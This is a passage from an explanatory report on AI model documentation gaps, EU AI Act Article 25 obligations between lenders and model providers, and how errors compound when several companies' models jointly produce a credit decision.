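Nearly every inventory had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholders. A lender that checked only whether each field was filled in would have missed the placeholders.

The tool may have reported zero for explainability only because it failed to recognise such entries. Erfan and colleagues warn that its method of extracting information may affect which fields appear. The tool also found no model with a stated intended use, although intended use has been a standard part of model cards since 2019, so it may have missed those entries too. It did find some entries on limitations, but the 16.74% figure may be too low for the same reason.

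Models with fuller documentation were also more likely to have their technical limitations listed. When the documentation named both a research paper and a dataset, it listed limitations for 49% of models, compared with 7% when it named neither. A lender choosing an open model could filter for those with a named paper and dataset, but about half the models that passed would still have no limitations listed.

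### Why the documents are incomplete

Providers sometimes leave documentation incomplete because they lack time, not because they are hiding something. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use such models in their software. Only 22% of the publishers fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. Of those who answered a question about obstacles, nearly two-thirds said time pressure always or often prevented complete documentation, while about 13% gave competitive concerns as a frequent reason.

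We can't learn much about OpenAI or Google from these answers, because people who publish a model's parameters have fewer secrets to protect than closed providers, which guard their parameters most closely. The researchers also received only 145 responses to about 2,500 invitations, and people with strong views on documentation may have been more likely to reply.

The users' main worry, which 42% chose as one of their top three risks, was that a model wouldn't perform as its publisher claimed. Incomplete or unclear documentation was chosen by 32%. When information was missing, many searched other websites, ran their own tests or switched to a different model. The lender could do the same, but testing takes staff time, and every other company that uses the model may be repeating the same tests.

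Publishers and users also disagreed about where information belongs. For example, most publishers put test results in a repository's README file, while the largest group of users expected them in the model card. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of 20 kinds of information. Some of this disagreement may come from the wording, because on Hugging Face the README file normally is the model card. But developers who usually work on other platforms may not know that and could miss information the publisher provided.

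Ajibode and colleagues asked model users and publishers what would help most. Users favoured a mandatory model-card template, while publishers preferred clear naming and version rules. A mandatory template would make missing entries obvious, but it wouldn't give publishers more time to fill them in. The 97,729 inventories without a real description suggest that if a platform only checked that text was present, publishers might enter text that describes nothing.

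### Secrets and misuse

Providers have two good reasons to hold some information back. Competitors could copy an expensive design or training method if they knew enough about it, and criminals could use a detailed account of a model's safeguards to get around them.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about the companies with the most capable models, which may have more to lose by disclosing. But the lender needs error rates, known weaknesses and notice of changes, which reveal little about how the provider trained the model or how a rival could build one like it.

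A more serious objection to publishing known weaknesses is that people could exploit them. Suppose the provider discovers that its model often counts transfers between a person's own accounts as income. The lender needs to know this, but an applicant who doesn't intend to repay could use a public warning to inflate their apparent income, by moving €2,000 back and forth between accounts before downloading a statement.

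The provider could give the warning to application developers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a general statement that the model makes mistakes with bank statements. Amironesei and Dunietz recognise the same conflict between informing readers and protecting sensitive information, and mention separate versions for different audiences as a way to keep documents readable. Separate versions take more work to maintain. An outside researcher would also be less likely to notice if a provider exaggerated a model's accuracy in a confidential document. The lender should therefore ask how the provider obtained each figure and repeat some of the tests.

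Secrecy is a much weaker argument when the lender asks about its own use of the model. Under the code's 14-day rule, it could send the provider these questions:

1. How often does the model omit or misread a payment when it summarises bank statements or similar tables, and how did you test this?
2. Which layouts, languages and document lengths make errors more likely?
3. What happens to a document that is too long, and does the API warn us?
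4. Did you run your published tests on the same version, at the same precision, that you provide to us?
5. What changed in the last update, and how much notice will you give before the next one?

None of these questions is about parameters, training data or details of safeguards. The provider may have no answer to the first if it never tested the model on bank statements. The lender would then know that its own test on 500 statements was the only evidence it had.

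## Explaining a decision when several companies' models produced it

Even full answers to those five questions would describe the language model in general, but the first applicant wants to know why she was refused. The lender owes her that explanation but holds only part of the evidence. Its staff can read the €1,400 in the summary and rerun the scoring model, but the salary went missing on the model provider's servers.

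Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes a general problem in Europe. The law is getting better at settling which organisation has to explain a decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Models, data services, business rules and employees all contribute to the result, and different companies may control them.

### What Article 25 gives the lender

Article 25 of the AI Act addresses part of this problem. It requires a company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model for it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help that the first company needs to comply with the Act. In the loan case, the lender provides the high-risk system and the model provider is the supplier. The EU added "AI model" to this paragraph of the article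 in July 2026, so a lender no longer has to argue that a model counts as a "component".

The paragraph doesn't list what information is necessary. It refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which two companies' lawyers could read very differently.

The article is more specific about a lender that buys a finished chat assistant for general office work and then uses it to assess borrowers. The lender would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's original provider would have to hand over technical documentation, tell the lender about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. This lender therefore has a clearer claim to a list of known failures than one that buys access to the model alone.

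The assistant's provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The paragraph on written agreements has no such exception. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses under that paragraph too, for example in their terms of use, unless they knew about and accepted the use. A lender should therefore read the terms before building anything.

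An open-source licence can release the publisher of a general-purpose model from the documentation duties in Article 53, but not from the written agreement. That requirement seems hard to meet in practice, because a company that lets anyone download its model doesn't know who is using it for credit scoring.

Even a supplier with a signed agreement doesn't have to answer every question. On Schnurr's reading, the lender must connect each request to a specific duty under the Act, and it can ask for more about a component that strongly affects the system's risks. The language model supplies the applicant's income figure, so the lender has a strong case for asking how accurate the model is, which inputs make it less accurate and how the provider tested it.

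The lender has a weaker case for getting help with one applicant's explanation, as it does under Article 53. The agreement only has to cover the help the lender needs to meet its duties as a provider under the AI Act, and those duties don't include explaining individual refusals. The model provider could argue that it has met its obligations without looking at the applicant's file.

The two companies are also likely to disagree about trade secrets. The article's clause protecting them mentions the paragraph on repurposed systems but not the one on written agreements. Schnurr points out that the Act's preamble protects suppliers' secrets in those agreements too, but the preamble isn't binding, so the companies would do best to specify in the contract what stays secret.

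The duty to have an agreement starts in December 2027, along with the lender's other duties as a provider, but guidance may come earlier. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain among those the European Commission planned for 2026. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission also promised later guidance on the duties of providers and deployers. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts.

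### When the lender has no contract with the model provider

Many companies use language models through a cloud company that hosts models from several providers. If the lender did this, its contract would be with the cloud company. Article 25 refers only to agreements between the lender and its suppliers, so on its face the lender would also need an agreement with the model provider, which may not know the lender exists.

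Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the lender. Every supplier could report to the lender directly, or each company could pass information to its own customer until it reaches the lender. He prefers the second, because a lender can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify. He finds some support in the Act's preamble, which refers to parts "incorporated by the provider into the AI system" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*). This wording suggests that the lender must have added the part itself.

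However, the article says little about what the model provider owes the cloud company, so the lender would depend on a contract it hasn't seen. AI agents make this even harder. An agent may call a search engine mid-task, and the search company can't tell that its results are going into a loan decision.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the lender about the high-risk system. Credit-scoring rules would then not apply to ordinary web services, but the model provider in the cloud example would also have no direct duty to the lender. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that its members supported. Those members include Microsoft, which sells cloud access to other companies' models. Schnurr says the views are his own.

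A lender can bargain for more than the Act requires. These terms would help most with explaining individual refusals:

1. The provider includes the exact version of the model in every response.
2. It gives notice before it changes the model, the filters around it or its numerical precision.
3. It keeps its own logs of the lender's requests for as long as applicants can complain.
4. It reruns a stored request on the original version if an applicant contests a decision.
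5. It lets an independent auditor inspect the model and the logs.

The second term has to require the provider to disclose changes without being asked, because the lender can't ask about a change it hasn't noticed. A large bank may be able to get all five terms, but a small lender will often have to accept a provider's standard terms, so it should compare those before it picks a provider.

### What the API returns with each summary

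The lender can also collect evidence when the model reads the statements, but the evidence available depends on what the provider's API returns.

| Information | What it could reveal about the missing salary | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, in full or summarised | Perhaps that the model counted only two salaries | The text may omit the real cause, and a summary may omit more |
| Token probabilities | Whether the model nearly wrote a different figure | Whether the figure is right |
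| Version identifier | Which model read the statements | Whether the provider changed a filter around the model |
| Notices of change and retirement | Whether the model changed after the lender tested it, and how long the lender can still rerun it | How the change affects bank statements |
| Stop code | Whether the summary broke off because of a length limit or a refusal | Whether a finished summary is complete |
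| Notice of a fallback | Whether a substitute model wrote the summary | Whether the usual model would have made the same mistake |

Token probabilities are the likelihoods that the model assigned to the pieces of words it wrote. They can be a badly misleading measure of reliability here. The model made its mistake when it left a payment out of the list. Once it has written that the salaries total €4,200 over three months, it will still give "€1,400" a probability close to 100%, because the division is correct.

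In 2025, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs gave developers summaries of the companies' newest models' reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI could return token probabilities for some models, while Anthropic offered none. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Providers change these features often, so the lender should check the current documentation for the exact model it plans to use.

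A lender should also request a fixed version of the model by name. Providers often offer a general name that points to the newest version, so a system that uses it can start running a different model even if the lender hasn't changed its own software. Some services also switch to a substitute when the requested model is overloaded or declines a request, so the lender needs to record which model answered.

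### Records for a complaint eight months later

Companies often save what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but according to Piernot, they often fail to save the model version, the prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the configuration, the thresholds and the later processing that shaped the result.

Suppose the first applicant complains eight months after her refusal. By then the provider has retired the model and the lender has retrained its own. The lender can reconstruct her case if it stored the following on the day:

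- the statements as she uploaded them, and the text that any software extracted from them
- the complete request to the language model, including standing instructions, settings and retrieved documents
- the complete response, including the version, the stop code and any reasoning
- any changes that the lender's software made to the summary afterwards
- the scoring model itself, with its inputs, the score and the threshold
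- the method that produced the reasons in her letter, with its baseline and random seed
- what the officer opened, changed and decided

With these records, the lender can run the old scoring model on the stored summary, get 0.10 again and recompute the reasons in the letter. It can then read the statements, find the third salary and show that the refusal came from a wrong income figure. This is enough to correct the decision, but the lender can't test why the language model left out the salary, because that requires the retired model.

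The provider may have useful logs, such as a record of which filters ran on her request. But Schnurr notes that the AI Act requires companies to keep logs only if they control them, and that a company using an API typically can't access the supplier's logs. The Act's usual minimum storage period of six months is also too short for this complaint. Bank statements are sensitive, so the lender shouldn't keep everything forever. It could base the storage period on the deadline for complaints and restrict who can open the files.

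### Combining two companies' explanations

The lender's records would be easier to interpret if the model provider also explained its part. Each company could describe how its own model responds to small changes, and the lender could multiply the two effects:

effect of a payment on the score = effect of the payment on the income figure × effect of the income figure on the score

This is the chain rule from calculus. If the provider correctly reported that the "Miller" payment had no effect on the income figure, the product would be zero, and the lender would learn that its system had not counted one of her salaries.

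Errors multiply too. Suppose an extra €300 of salary over three months actually raises an applicant's average monthly income by €100, and each extra €100 of income adds 0.05 to her score. If both companies overstate their effect by 20%, the provider reports €120 and the lender reports 0.06 per €100. The combined explanation then says the extra €300 adds 1.2 × 0.06 = 0.072 instead of 0.05, which is 44% too high. If she needed 0.10 more, she would conclude that about €420 of extra salary was enough, when she needed €600. If four companies in a chain each overstated their effect by 20%, the combined explanation would overstate the total effect by 1.2⁴ − 1, or about 107%.

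Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, prove a more general result. They consider a chain of models in which each company explains its own model by a local linear approximation, as LIME does when it fits a straight line near one applicant. No company can examine the models before its own, so it combines its explanation with the one it received. The last company's combined explanation then has an error with this upper limit:

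expected squared error ≤ C₃^(d−1) × e + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2))

Here d is the number of models in the chain and e is the expected squared error of the first company's explanation. The other two terms are constants:

C₃ = C₁ + kσ²

C₄ = C₂ × kσ²

C₁ is an upper bound on how much a small change in any model's input can change its output, C₂ is an upper bound on the size of the true effects, k is the number of values each model outputs, and σ² is the variance of the errors in each company's explanation of its own model.

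If C₃ is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. For example, if C₁ and C₂ are both 1, and kσ² and e are both 0.1, the limit is 0.21 for two models, 0.46 for four and 1.59 for ten. But if every model halves the changes it receives, C₁ is 0.25, C₃ is 0.35, and the limit never exceeds about 0.15, however long the chain is. The exponential growth that Hopkins and colleagues emphasise therefore depends on which models are in the chain.

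The proof assumes that each company's errors average to zero and are independent of the errors before them. It also assumes that all the models are smooth, so a tiny change in the input never makes the output jump.

The 20% example is simpler than the theorem and violates the first assumption, because both companies err in the same direction. If one company overstated its effect by 20% and the other understated its effect by 20%, the result would be only 4% too low. Random errors sometimes cancel like this for a single applicant, but the expected squared error can still grow because squaring removes the signs.

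The theorem applies only loosely to the loan case. The output of a scoring model built from decision trees changes in jumps, and a bank statement can't change by a tiny amount, since a line is either there or not. Companies that use the same explanation software may also share its biases. Hopkins and colleagues construct a chain that reaches the upper limit, which proves that no smaller upper limit would hold for every chain, but their example doesn't show how close real chains get.

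### What happened in the simulation

Hopkins and colleagues also simulated such chains, including branching ones in which several models feed into the next. Each model was a small neural network that received 12 artificial features of an invented person and the outputs of the models before it. In each of 50 trials, the researchers explained the results for 100 invented people in two ways. For the end-to-end explanation, they applied LIME to the whole chain. For the supply-chain explanation, they applied LIME to each model separately and combined the explanations using the chain rule.

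The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains became longer and wider. The researchers then calculated how far a person would have to move in each direction to change the decision. The distance was consistently longer with the supply-chain explanation, so following it would take more effort for the same result.

The setting is very artificial, with no language model and no real applicants. The researchers note that their training conditions aren't necessarily realistic. They think they could even have used untrained networks, because they were only comparing explanations. They gave LIME only 50 or 100 samples per explanation, although the paper describes hundreds or thousands as typical. More samples would probably have made both kinds of explanation more accurate and reduced the gap between them.

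The end-to-end explanations also contained sampling errors, so not all of the disagreement came from the chain. But those errors would tend to make the end-to-end explanations worse guides, and they were still consistently better than the combined ones. Combining the explanations was therefore probably part of the problem, though the size of the effect in a real loan system is unknown.

### Testing the whole product

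The lender can avoid the chain rule by treating both models as one. It changes the bank statements, runs the language model and then the scoring model, and measures how the score changes. The result doesn't depend on the provider's explanation.

The obstacle is cost. Hopkins and colleagues expect that running upstream models often enough for LIME could increase a company's API costs by several orders of magnitude, and they assume companies would do this only when absolutely necessary. Suppose the provider charges €0.02 per summary. Explaining one refusal with 1,000 altered statements would cost €20, and explaining 10,000 refusals a month would cost €200,000.

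Explaining a contested refusal takes far fewer runs. If the first applicant's statements list 12 incoming payments, the lender could delete one at a time and request five summaries of each version. With five summaries of the original, that makes 65 runs and costs €1.30. If deleting either of two salaries lowers the score but deleting "Miller 2,100.00" leaves it at 0.10, the lender has found the payment that its system ignored.

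So the lender could explain the scoring model for every refusal, which costs almost nothing, and test the whole product when someone complains. It should also test a random sample of refusals, because many people with a wrong figure in their file will never complain. The lender has to do all this before the provider retires the model.

### More accurate explanations or fewer companies

Hopkins and colleagues conclude from their theorem that lawmakers who want to require explanations have two options. They could limit how long and wide the chain may be, or they could require every upstream company's explanation to be accurate to within a tolerance that gets stricter as the chain grows.

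The second option quickly becomes demanding as more companies are involved. In the simple example, if the final overstatement can be at most 20%, two companies can each overstate by about 9.5%, but four can each overstate by only about 4.7%. A language model's provider would struggle to show that it had met such a target, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how faithful an explanation is. The provider would also have to explain how its model handles the lender's statements under the lender's instructions. Article 25 requires "other assistance" but doesn't mention explanations, so the lender would need a contract that requires the provider to supply them.

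Shortening the chain is more promising, although the number of companies matters most. The errors in the theorem build up because no company can examine the models before its own. If a single vendor supplied both the language model and the scoring model, it could run the whole chain and explain it directly. The lender would then depend on that vendor for the reasons in its letters and lose its access to the scoring model. If the lender has the staff, it could instead run a language model with public parameters on its own computers, which would remove the company boundary without these drawbacks.

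The lender can also check the output that one model passes to the next. The language model gives the scoring model a readable figure, €1,400, which an officer can compare with the statements without any explanation from the provider. This would not work if the models exchanged a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning.

It would also fail if the lender had fine-tuned the provider's model, meaning trained it further on the lender's data, to produce the score directly. Hopkins and colleagues compare such combinations to a blended soup, because nobody can easily separate each company's contribution. A lender that wants to explain its decisions therefore has good reason to keep the two models separate, even if a single fine-tuned model would be slightly more accurate.

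### An auditor with access to both companies

The lender doesn't want to show the provider its scoring model, and the provider doesn't want to show the lender its logs or parameters. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could examine all of these. The auditor could rerun the contested request, check the activations of the provider's model for signs that it recognised the salary, and trace how the wrong figure affected the score.

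Schnurr recommends this route for information that is too sensitive to give to the lender, such as security weaknesses or the sources of training data. A trusted third party could verify the information and pass on only its conclusion, or the supplier could give the information to a supervisor. Article 25 provides no separate legal basis for either option, because it requires the supplier to help the lender. He thinks the companies could arrange for a third party in their contract, but giving the information to a supervisor instead would need official guidance on when this fulfils the supplier's duty.

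An auditor's conclusion would help the lender more than the applicant. She would still have to trust a report she can't check, though it would come from someone with less reason to defend the refusal. An audit is also far too expensive for one loan. It makes more sense after a pattern of complaints, or as a yearly check that several lenders using the same model pay for together.

### Tracing where the language model came from

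The chain starts before the language model, because developers train new models on data that older models have written, sorted or filtered. A fault can pass from one model to the next. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording these dependencies in a diagram called a model map. It shows the datasets, websites, tests and other models that contributed to a model, and labels each link with one of 13 types, such as training data or data filtering.

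The researchers mapped 15 families of models by hand, using technical reports from 2023 to 2025. They recorded 1,161 different items and 2,778 links, with some items as many as nine steps away from the final model. In one case, Claude 4 repeated false statements generated by an earlier model, Claude 3, whose outputs Anthropic had accidentally collected from the web and used to train the new model. In another, the developers of OLMo 3 avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence, but Llama had rewritten some of the training prompts several steps earlier.

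A design choice early in the chain can also limit what later companies can do. In a separate experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers. They trained base models to satisfy various definitions of fairness, then retrained the last layer of each for a fairness goal that sometimes differed from the original. The more strictly a base model had followed its definition, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness the retrained models could achieve. A lender that fine-tunes a provider's model might therefore search its own data for the cause of a problem that began with the provider. The experiment doesn't show whether retraining the whole model would have the same result.

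Maps are least complete for the models that most lenders would use through an API. The map for OLMo 3, an open model, has 681 items, while Claude 4's has only 56. Hong and colleagues attribute the small size of closed models' maps to a lack of disclosure, so Claude 4's history isn't necessarily simpler. Even open models' maps contain items of unknown origin. The researchers used only one document per item and may have missed links that developers disclosed elsewhere.

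A model map could help the lender decide what to test. If a map showed that the language model was trained to read bank statements using examples that an older model wrote, the lender could check whether both models miss payments from private individuals. The lender can't use the map to explain why it refused one applicant, and the map doesn't include the products that companies build on the model.
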